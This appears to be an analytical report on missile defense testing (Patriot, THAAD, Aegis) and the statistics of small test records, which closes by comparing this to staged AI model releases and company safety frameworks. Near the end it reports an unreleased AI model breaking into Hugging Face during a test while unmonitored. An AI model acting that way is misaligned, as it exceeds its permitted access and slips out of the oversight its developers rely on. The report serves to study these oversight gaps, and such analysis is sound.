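| Hours without a restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
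|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The radar would lose a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The error hardly mattered in the use Patriot's designers had planned. They expected a battery to move after a few hours to avoid detection, and to shoot at targets flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. After four hours, the gate for such a target would have shifted about nine meters. At Dhahran it shifted roughly 75 times as far, because the target was three times as fast and the battery had run 25 times as long. A test against a faster missile would have exposed the fault only if the testers had also left the system on for a day.

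The Army had a warning on February 11, when its Patriot office received data from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. The data showed that the range gate shifted 20 percent after eight hours. Officials wrote a correction and released it on February 16. But they assumed that other users did not run the system for that long, and they never used the data to calculate when it would stop working, though the calculation is simple. At that rate, the gate would reach a 50 percent shift, the point at which the system fails, after 20 hours.

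On February 21 the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. A crew that knew the limit could have restarted the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

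Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against using external ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. After the war, the Army therefore had to reconstruct most engagements from reports, a few printouts and craters.

According to Sullivan and colleagues, the Army's official success rate for Patriot fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992. The last figure represents 26 successes in about 44 engagements. An engagement meant firing one or more Patriots at a Scud, and the Army counted it as a success if the Patriots destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead or diverted it from the defended area.

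Davis examined the evidence for a figure of about 70 percent that the Patriot project manager had presented in February 1992. One source was a spreadsheet compiled largely from telephone calls. Its supporting notes included cases in which Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other source was a draft report based on one engineer's work. He spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when troops had often filled in the craters. A photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead turned out to show a fuel tank.

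The Army also treated a lack of reported damage as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Hildreth (1992), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, thought this might be reasonable in a city but not in open desert. The method can greatly overstate Patriot's success. If Patriot missed all ten warheads it engaged and searchers found only six of the craters, the Army would record four kills.

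Hildreth found one claimed kill with credible data at every stage, from the Scud's launch to the search on the ground. He also objected to a scoring system that had no category for "probable" or "unknown". (The Army's revised study did score two engagements as unknown.)

That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report that shares its main title with Davis's testimony, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing debris after the intercept. In another 16 percent, the Army had only weaker evidence, such as computer records showing that a Patriot had come close. But Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, where it had little or no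 chance of destroying the Scud.

The 9 percent often quoted as Patriot's success rate in the war counts only the successes the Army could document well. The title of GAO's report includes the words "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed", and the data can't conclusively show how often Patriot failed either.

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who later criticized the homeland defense tests, tried to fill the gap with television footage. He and his colleague George Lewis eventually scored 27 to 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. The GAO report *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected footage as evidence, on the advice of experts from universities, industry and government. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and the missiles could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between frames. A single camera also cannot measure distance in three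 dimensions.

The physicists' panel found most of these objections weak. A slow camera can reveal a wide miss even though it cannot confirm a hit. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least as far from the Scud as the Scud travels in three video frames. For a camera viewing the Scud from the side at high altitude, that is about 200 meters, and a Patriot had to explode within ten meters. The videos also showed flashes on the ground where warheads seemed to land, and the panel could find no other convincing explanation for the flashes.

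The two counts cannot both be right, because Postol and Lewis found at least 26 failures in the engagements they could see, while the Army reported 18 in the whole war. The panel did not repeat the measurements on the tapes, and the Army's scores for individual Scuds remained secret, so outsiders could not find where the two counts disagreed. But Israel's wartime defense minister and military chief of staff both later said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's 59 percent looks much too high. The true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to some way above GAO's 9 percent.

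### The friendly aircraft of 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army had improved PAC-2 and added PAC-3, a new interceptor that rams its target. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the task force judged the ninth a probable success.

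Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, called the Army's claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), she pointed out that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches but only nine intercepts. A missile heading for empty desert does not count as a miss for Patriot, so nine out of nine is a fair score for the interceptors, though it does not show how much territory they protected.

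Nine successes in nine attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 66 percent (the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up. The task force acknowledged this but noted that their short range and the need to hit possible chemical warheads at high altitude made interception harder.

Patriot also shot down two friendly jets. On March 23, 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Early in April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

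The batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft in that war, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen as such a missile, coming straight at them. The crew queried its identity electronically and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired, as the rules allowed.

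American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command concluded that a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment led Patriot to misidentify the jet, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal reported that British investigators suspected a power failure in that equipment too, but also blamed the American side's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The generic criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and nobody had adapted them to a war in which no Iraqi aircraft were flying to launch one. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, according to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*.

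The Defense Science Board looked at all three incidents and blamed three shortfalls:

- The main identification system "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

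Automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew has seconds to respond. In 2003, there were nine hostile missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. A system that mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile would have made two such errors in the war, about the number that occurred. An error rate that small would be hard to detect on a test range, where a few drones stand in for the enemy and there is little other air traffic.

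The task force wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. When the Army tested a new version of Patriot in 2012 and 2013, DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, a shortfall it had also found with two earlier versions. DOT&E reported better training with a version that the Army tested in 2022 and 2023. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares a more recent case with the shootings of 2003 and the Navy's downing of its own jet over the Red Sea in December 2024.

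Patriot's tests against missiles have gone well since then. In May 2012 a fault in the launch sequence caused a miss, but the Army repeated the shot and hit the target. DOT&E reported that the version tested in 2012 and 2013 performed worse than an earlier one against some threats, and that its ground equipment did not meet the reliability requirement. In 2017 Patriot hit all five targets: three short-range ballistic missiles, one medium-range ballistic missile and one cruise missile. That November it intercepted two close-range ballistic missiles at nearly the same time.

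### THAAD's climb to longer ranges

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) was designed from the start to stop ballistic missiles. Its truck-launched interceptors ram warheads near the end of the warheads' flight, inside the atmosphere or just above it. In the 1990s, its first six intercept attempts failed and the next two succeeded. The program then redesigned the interceptor and tested it against targets of increasing range.

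| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2010 | One short-range missile at a time | Seven hits; faulty targets spoiled some other tests |
| October 2011 | Two short-range missiles, nearly at once | Both hit |
| October 2012 | Medium-range missile, the first for THAAD | Hit |
| September 2013 | Medium-range missile, in a test with Aegis | Hit |
| November 2015 | One short-range and one medium-range missile | Both hit |
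| July 11, 2017 | Intermediate-range missile, the first for THAAD | Hit |
| July 30, 2017 | Medium-range missile | Hit |
| August 2019 | Medium-range missile, with the launcher far from the radar | Hit |

This is the strongest test record of any system discussed so far. Sixteen hits in 16 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of about 79 percent or higher if the attempts had been identical. The program also raised the difficulty in steps, which many others only promised to do.

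Even so, the Army deployed THAAD against a harder threat before testing the system against it. In April 2013, the Pentagon sent a battery to Guam after threats from North Korea. A North Korean missile would need intermediate range to reach Guam, and THAAD was not tested against a missile of that class until July 2017. It hit the target, which supported the earlier decision, but that was only one intercept.

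The Missile Defense Agency cancelled a THAAD flight test in fiscal 2024 because real-world events had made the unit unavailable and affected the equipment. It moved the test's requirements to one planned for fiscal 2027, leaving about eight years between interceptor flight tests. Meanwhile, the agency has kept changing THAAD's software and the radar's hardware, partly in response to what happened in combat. DOT&E wants proper operational tests of these updates.

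### Missiles from Iran and Yemen

In April 2024 two Aegis destroyers shot down Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, using SM-3 Block IB interceptors. DOT&E called this the first such success in combat. Aegis ships engaged Iranian missiles again the following fiscal year, and THAAD helped defend Israel against missiles from Iran and the Houthis in Yemen. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran also fired a salvo at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that Patriot was defending.

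DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report lists sustained operations during the 12-day war among the year's four significant new capabilities. It says THAAD demonstrated capability against Iranian and Houthi missiles, but credits Patriot with only "some capability" against a raid at Al Udeid.

The table compares the systems' tests with their combat use up to September 2025.

| System | Tested against | Used in combat against | Still open, according to DOT&E |
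|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Short- and medium-range missiles, aircraft, cruise missiles | Iraqi, Iranian and Russian attacks | Performance in Ukraine; no accredited model for system-wide ground tests |
| THAAD | Short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles | Iranian and Houthi missiles | More complex engagements and raids |
| Aegis with SM-3 | Missiles whose warheads separate in simple or complex ways, and missiles that stay whole | Iranian missiles | Some missile types, features and raid sizes |

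The 12-day war did not change DOT&E's overall rating of the regional defenses. In both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, DOT&E credited them with stopping "a small number" of medium- or intermediate-range missiles and "representative raids" of short-range ones. Hitting some missiles in a large attack does not show how many the defense could stop at once, and DOT&E's public report gives no count of missiles fired, engaged or missed, though the classified version may.

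THAAD's combat evidence also comes from an easier class of missile than the hardest one it has been tested against. On a least-energy path, a missile flying 2,000 km from Yemen to Israel comes down at about 4.1 km/s, and one flying 3,400 km from North Korea to Guam comes down about a quarter faster. Success over Israel is therefore good evidence that THAAD can defend Israel, but much weaker evidence that it can defend Guam.

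### What a war can and cannot test

In war, the missiles are the enemy's own, with whatever changes its engineers have made, and the crew may have been on duty for weeks. No test range can reproduce these conditions. Sullivan and colleagues thought that Patriot's experience in 1991 was more realistic and far more extensive than anything a test range could offer. The drifting clock, the Scuds that broke up and the crowded sky of 2003 all involved conditions that Patriot's designers had not planned for, and Patriot met them armed with live interceptors.

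In a test, engineers know the target's speed and shape, and instruments record how close the interceptor came. At White Sands, the Army's missile range in New Mexico, cameras film Patriot tests at 120 to 250 frames a second. If the interceptor misses, engineers can repeat the shot, as they did in 2012. In combat, the enemy's missile may have been a dud or off course anyway, and several defenders may have fired at it. Analysts cannot repeat the attack with one interceptor fewer to see whether that interceptor made a difference.

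Combat data can still be very good if someone plans to collect them. In 1991 the Army had only a few recordings and one person with a camera, who inspected craters after they had been filled in, but in fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency extensively analyzed how its systems had performed in real events. DOT&E found the analysis highly valuable for judging performance, improving software and tactics, and choosing features to add to future tests.

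Patriot is the exception, although it has probably seen more varied combat than the others. Ukraine has used it against Russian attacks since 2023, but DOT&E reported in March 2026 that it "does not have access to the U.S. Army's data to assess Patriot's performance" in Ukraine. The public report does not explain why DOT&E, which can ask for the data, does not have them. The Army manages Patriot separately from the Missile Defense Agency's systems.

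The missing data matter more because Patriot's simulation is also weak. The Army has been developing a model of a Patriot battalion for ground tests of the combined missile defenses. By fiscal 2024 it had not given the testers enough evidence to accredit that model for judging performance, and a year later DOT&E still listed an accredited Patriot model as missing. Records from Ukraine could help the Army check the model against real Russian missiles, including attacks by several at once, and DOT&E would need those records to judge whether the model was right.

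## What a record against easy targets implies about harder ones

THAAD hit its target in all 16 tests, but those tests covered only some kinds of missile. Simple arithmetic on that record lets us estimate how reliably THAAD would hit more missiles of the same kinds. The record is much weaker evidence about missiles that are harder to hit, and more easy tests would add little to it.

### How much a perfect record proves

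If a weapon succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. A weapon that works half the time will hit three targets in a row one time in eight, so three straight hits hardly rule out a success rate of one half. By convention, statisticians rule out any success rate that would produce the record less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest remaining rate is the 95 percent lower confidence bound, which is 0.05^(1/*n*) after *n* successes and no failures.

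| Straight successes | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 59 | 95% |

(The figures given earlier for Patriot's nine successes and THAAD's 16, 66 and 79 percent, are lower because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow 2.5 percent for error at each end.)

To show a 90 percent success rate with 90 percent confidence, a program needs 22 straight successes, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If one test fails, it needs 38 tests in all. Good weapons can also fall short of this standard. A weapon that succeeds exactly 90 percent of the time has only a 10 percent chance of passing all 22 tests, and only a weapon with a true rate of about 99 percent or higher has at least an 80 percent chance.

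The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a study by a panel of statisticians, gives a smaller example. In a test of eight trials, all eight must succeed to show with 80 percent confidence that a system is at least 81 percent reliable. A system needs a true reliability of about 97 percent to have even a 79 percent chance of passing that test. The panel concluded that testers need "either large samples or modest goals in inference or both". The council's later *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation*, a study of the Army's Stryker armored vehicle, found that the planned operational test had too few trials to meet the usual standards of statistical proof. Its panel suspected the same of most major weapons.

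The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. In March 2015 DOT&E reported that THAAD had hit all ten of its targets since fiscal 2007. Ten out of ten gives a lower bound of 74 percent, but only for a similar mix of missiles. The evidence for each class is thinner:

| Target | THAAD's record | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range, warhead stays attached to the rocket | 5 of 5 | 55% |
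| Short-range, warhead separates | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Medium-range | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| Intermediate-range | No tests | None |

These bounds are too pessimistic if success against one class is evidence about another. How pessimistic depends on how much performance falls between classes.

### The size of the drop

A convenient way to describe that fall uses odds. A success rate of 90 percent means odds of nine to one. If *d* is the drop in the natural logarithm of the odds, then

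ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − *d*,

where *p*₁ is the success rate against the easier class and *p*₂ the rate against the harder one. Each unit of *d* divides the odds by about 2.7.

| Drop *d* | Starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 97% |
| 2 | 55% | 93% |
| 3 | 31% | 83% |

A weapon with a large margin against easy targets can therefore tolerate a sizable drop in its success rate against harder ones. But a program would need 299 straight successes to show a rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. *d* could also be greater than three. If a kill vehicle cannot tell a warhead from a good decoy, its success rate may fall to the level of chance.

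The results of easy tests depend on *p*₁ but not on *d*, so a hundred more would improve the estimate of *p*₁ and leave *d* as uncertain as before.

Suppose analysts know that a weapon succeeds 90 percent of the time against easy targets, and think its log-odds of success against harder ones are equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 lower. Those drops imply success rates of 90, 77, 55 and 31 percent, so the analysts' forecast for the harder class is the average, 63 percent. More easy tests would not change it. One hard test would raise it to 71 percent if the weapon hit, or lower it to 50 percent if it missed. Three hard tests would raise it to 80 percent if all hit, or lower it to 37 percent if all missed.

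The size of a drop in reliability between developmental and operational tests can be hard to measure, even with far more data than missile programs have. Vehicles are typically 20 to 50 percent less reliable in operational tests. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues compared the two kinds of tests for the Stryker vehicle, using data that covered about 260,000 miles and 199 serious failures. Their best estimate was that Strykers went 0.83 times as far between failures in the operational test as in developmental testing. But the data were consistent with anything from 0.53 to 1.26, so the Strykers might even have done better in the operational test.

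### When classes can share their data

Analysts can use a hierarchical Bayesian model to help estimate the success or failure rate of a class with few tests from the results of well-tested classes. The model gives each class its own rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution.

Pooling data across variants and test phases worked well for the Stryker because its variants share a chassis. The commander's version broke down once in 8,494 miles of operational testing, so the standard calculation gave 8,494 miles between failures. That was implausible, since no single vehicle had driven much more than 2,000 miles in the test and the estimate from developmental testing was about 2,200. With the pooled data, Dickinson and colleagues got a more believable estimate of about 2,700 miles. They could also estimate the reliability of the ambulance version, which had not failed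 in its short test, though the range was wide (roughly 750 to 7,250 miles).

Pooling is sound if the same failure mechanisms operate in both classes. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, a chapter of the later Stryker study, uses ball bearings as an example. Rough ground may damage bearings twice as often in an operational test as in a developmental one. If that ratio was about the same for earlier vehicles, analysts can use it to adjust the developmental data for a new vehicle. Engineers can also examine the broken bearings to see whether shocks or ordinary wear broke them.

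A statistical check for differences between the classes is a poor substitute for that kind of engineering evidence. With small samples, the check will usually miss even a large difference, and analysts may then pool data that do not belong together. The National Academies thought pooling was often fairly straightforward for traits such as whether a vehicle fits in a transport aircraft. They were much more cautious about combat effectiveness, which depends on the situation and includes whether an interceptor hits its target.

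A harder class of targets can also trigger a failure mode that the easy tests never did. The National Academies' *Technical Details on Combining Information in Estimation* presents a method for a system with two failure modes found in developmental testing. The analyst assigns probabilities to four cases (neither mode remains, only the first, only the second, or both), then updates them with operational data. The method accounts for repairs that may not have worked, but not for a third mode that first appears in the harder conditions. An earlier National Academies report noted that some failure modes appear only in operational tests.

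Without tests against the harder class, any estimate of its success rate depends mostly on how much the analyst assumes classes differ. If the log-odds of success across classes follow a bell curve centered on a 90 percent success rate, the 95 percent range for an untested class is 77 to 96 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 15 to 99.8 percent with a standard deviation of 2. Data from one or two classes can hardly show which standard deviation is right. Both ranges may also be too optimistic, because they treat the new class as a random draw even though it is known to be harder.

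### Why four shots may be little better than one

Commanders can make up for a mediocre interceptor by firing several at each warhead. If each of four interceptors has a 55 percent chance of hitting and they fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 percent.

But one error can defeat the whole salvo, for example if a radar loses the warhead or the defense mistakes it for a decoy. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the chance of destroying a warhead as

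*K* = (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ],

where *c* is the chance of a shared failure, *k* is each interceptor's chance when there is none, and *n* is the number of interceptors.

Suppose a shared failure occurs 30 percent of the time, and the 55 percent success rate from single shots already includes it. Each interceptor must then succeed about 79 percent of the time when there is no shared failure (0.55/0.70). Four of them would almost always destroy the warhead, so the salvo succeeds about 70 percent of the time overall. If the 55 percent rate excludes shared failures, the salvo succeeds 67 percent of the time. In either case, firing 100 interceptors would not raise the success rate above 70 percent.

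Tests with one interceptor cannot detect this problem, because they produce hits 55 percent of the time whether misses are independent or share a cause. Tests with four-interceptor salvos could reveal it, because all four would miss 30 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. But the homeland system has fired only one salvo at a target, and it had two interceptors.

When the standard is high, even a rare failure matters if it affects every interceptor fired at a warhead. In the late 1990s, planners wanted a national missile defense that would destroy 95 percent of an attack with 95 percent confidence, firing four interceptors at each warhead. For 20 warheads, Wilkening took this to mean a 67 percent chance that none got through. That requires about a 98 percent chance of destroying each warhead, so the defense would fall short if these shared failures occurred 3 percent of the time, however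 many interceptors it fired.

Easy tests can miss a fault that every interceptor has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* notes that the battery problem behind the July 2013 miss was apparently common to both types of interceptor then in service. It had not appeared in earlier tests under less stressful conditions. Such a fault would not necessarily disable a whole salvo, but if the same conditions triggered it in each interceptor, their failures would no longer be independent.

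### What an accredited simulation can add

A good simulation can estimate results for conditions between those tested, such as engagements at angles or distances between those of two live tests. It can also help testers choose their next shot by showing which conditions matter most. And it can repeat an engagement thousands of times with small changes, at little cost.

But repetition removes only random error. After 10,000 runs, analysts know the simulated success rate to within about one percentage point, but the real rate may be very different. Suppose two simulations both predict 90 percent success against easy targets. For the harder class, one has a drop of 1 in log-odds and the other a drop of 3, so they predict 77 and 31 percent. Live tests that confirm the 90 percent figure can't show which simulation is right about the harder class. The analyst has moved the unknown drop from the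 statistics into the simulation's code, where it is harder to see. The Navy's raid simulation has this weakness for missiles that no test target can imitate.

Missile defense simulations have erred in the weapon's favor. In 2018 GAO reported that independent testers had compared simulated radar tracks with real ones and found that some simulated radars outperformed the actual radars. This exaggerated the ability of Aegis ships to launch at missiles tracked by remote sensors. In another ground test, the simulation of one part of the system replaced the intended threat with its own, so the parts did not all face the same attack. GAO warned that a single undetected modeling error could distort the results for the whole missile defense system.

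The Missile Defense Agency once had a sensible remedy. It listed the conditions in which its models were uncertain and needed flight data. A second list covered conditions in which it did not expect the models to be reliable and would have to rely on measurements alone. It then assigned the items to particular flight tests and tracked its progress. *Independent Assessment of Missile Defense Agency Processes for Flight Test Planning* (Buontempo, Hong and colleagues, 2022), an IDA study that the agency requested, found that the agency no longer planned its test program around these lists. The agency routinely used unaccredited models. Staff had to declare this to the agency's leaders, but the leaders routinely accepted the results without an explicit caveat.

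### Spreading a few tests across many conditions

Henry Dubin, the technical director of the Army's operational test command, asked the 1998 panel how to learn about many scenarios from tests in only a few. The panel called this "Dubin's challenge". When there are fewer tests than scenarios, testers must assume that the scenarios have something in common, then check that assumption as well as they can.

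The National Research Council used the example of a missile fired at four distances, once with and once without smoke or other obscurants at each, to show the gain from analyzing scenarios together. This gives one measurement for each of eight scenarios. If analysts assume that obscurants add the same amount to the miss distance at every range, the variance of each estimate is 37.5 percent lower than if they analyze the scenarios separately. If they also assume that miss distance increases linearly with range, the variance is 52.5 to 72.5 percent lower, depending on the scenario. If the assumptions are wrong, the estimates will be precise but misleading.

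Missile defense testers could apply the same idea to three features of an attack. Speed, decoys and the number of missiles, at two levels each, make eight combinations. A program with four tests could choose these:

| Test | Speed | Decoys | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | No | One |
| B | Slow | Yes | One |
| C | Slow | No | Two |
| D | Fast | Yes | Two |

Each difficult feature appears in two tests, and every pairing of two features appears once. Analysts would learn nothing about any of the three features from four shots at one slow missile without decoys. But this plan cannot separate the effect of one feature from the combined effect of the other two. If fast missiles with decoys are especially difficult, analysts might blame the second missile, and they would need further tests to identify the actual cause.

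Testers also learn very little from four hits or misses. They learn more if they measure how far the interceptor missed by, how soon it picked out the warhead, or how close it came to choosing the wrong object. The National Research Council recommended such continuous measures where possible. It also advised concentrating tests where performance changes fastest. If an interceptor nearly always hits at short range and nearly always misses at long range, the most informative shots are at ranges in between.

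In the later Stryker study, the National Research Council recommended testing under more extreme conditions than troops would typically meet. It also suggested splitting operational tests into a learning stage and a confirming stage, so that the same few trials don't have to serve both purposes. A test that mirrors the expected mix of missions is good for estimating average performance in that mix, but most of its trials may cover conditions the weapon was already likely to handle well.

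### Are hard tests too expensive?

Program managers can fairly object that each flight test uses up an interceptor and at least one target, and takes years to plan. A failure can also stop a program. Buontempo and colleagues noted that two successive failures of the newer homeland interceptor led to a two-year break in flight tests. Failures may also encourage enemies and worry the troops who depend on the weapon, so the Missile Defense Agency favors tests likely to succeed. But Buontempo and colleagues wrote that such tests can "skirt or delay the discovery of limitations".

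The Pentagon should weigh the cost of a hard test against the cost of a wrong decision, as the National Research Council recommended. Suppose the weapon with a forecast of 63 percent against the harder class is worth fielding only if its success rate is above 60 percent, and that each percentage point above that line gains $100 million and each point below it loses $100 million. Without a hard test, the Pentagon would field the weapon. A miss in a hard test would lower the forecast to just under 50 percent, so the Pentagon would hold the weapon back and avoid an expected loss of about $1.05 billion. The chance of a miss is 37 percent, which makes the test worth up to about $390 million. Another easy test would be worth nothing here, because neither result would change the decision.

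The dollar figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The panel acknowledged that officials would have to put a value on soldiers' lives, and that testing one weapon may leave less money for testing another. A hard test is also worth less if the program will field the weapon whatever the result. But rough figures are often enough to show whether a test is worth the money. The realistic tests that led to the Sergeant York's cancellation cost about three percent of what the Army had spent on the gun.

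Managers have a better case for easy tests when a design is immature, since failures against simple targets are easier to diagnose. The National Research Council advised against starting operational tests before a design is mature. That is a reason to run the easy tests first, but not to keep repeating them once the weapon passes.

Ground-chamber tests and flights past decoys can settle part of a hard problem without a full intercept, but they may miss faults that appear only when the whole system works together.

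If money runs out or a flight test is cancelled, the question the test was meant to answer stays open. Buontempo and colleagues found that the Missile Defense Agency often moved such questions to ground tests, simulations or analysis, which give less confidence than a flight. The agency had no formal way to record how much confidence it lost by doing so.

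## How AI developers widen access to their models in stages

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra could break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

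In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few users, or releases it with limited functions, and widens access later. Before each step, the developer has to judge how far the results so far apply to the next group of users, much as a missile program does when it moves to a new class of target.

### What the developer approves

A developer approves a model together with the safeguards that prevent its misuse. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), account checks and monitoring. If the developer changes the model or the safeguards, earlier test results may no longer apply.

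Moving from the easier class to the harder one means going from vetted users to anyone with an account, from known attacks to skilled attackers who invent new methods, and from tasks on isolated machines to live systems with real data.

Unlike weapons, models often go to the first users in their most powerful form. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to relax its safeguards for some partners and rely instead on vetting those partners, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI likewise planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers, then to users of Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. Such users can show what the model can do, but they show much less about whether the public version's safeguards will hold, because they have little reason to attack those safeguards.

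A limited release can also miss failures that are rare per task but would happen often at public scale. Suppose vetted users complete 100,000 tasks without a serious incident. The true rate could still be as high as three per 100,000 (at 95 percent confidence). If the public then runs 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious incidents a day, even if the public used the model exactly as the vetted users had.

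### From GPT-2 to written frameworks

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use such models for disinformation. It released four versions between February and November, from smallest to largest. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, quotes the company's aim of giving "people time to assess the properties of these models" after each stage. But each version was more capable than the last, so a lack of misuse of the smaller ones was only indirect evidence about the largest. OpenAI also couldn't take back a model once people had downloaded it. Today's leading companies mostly run their models on computers they control, so they can withdraw access within hours.

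Developers now also write down in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions, and a board committee oversees the process. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

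In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes: Astra's possible Critical rating, and a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that covers only public releases would miss such a case.

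Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that general promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead. But the change also turned a condition for release into a matter of judgment. A later revision confirmed that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.

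Version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been harder to apply. In February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated an earlier announcement to say it was adding "tracked" levels in some fields. Version 3.1 also raised one security standard and added a governance section. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the first two changes but called the governance section thin because the company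 still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

### Which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop

An attacker can misuse a model through an ordinary account, or steal its weights, the numbers that define it. Theft is worse in one respect, because the thief can run the model with no safeguards at all. RAND, an American research organization, sorted potential thieves into five tiers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

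| Tier | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

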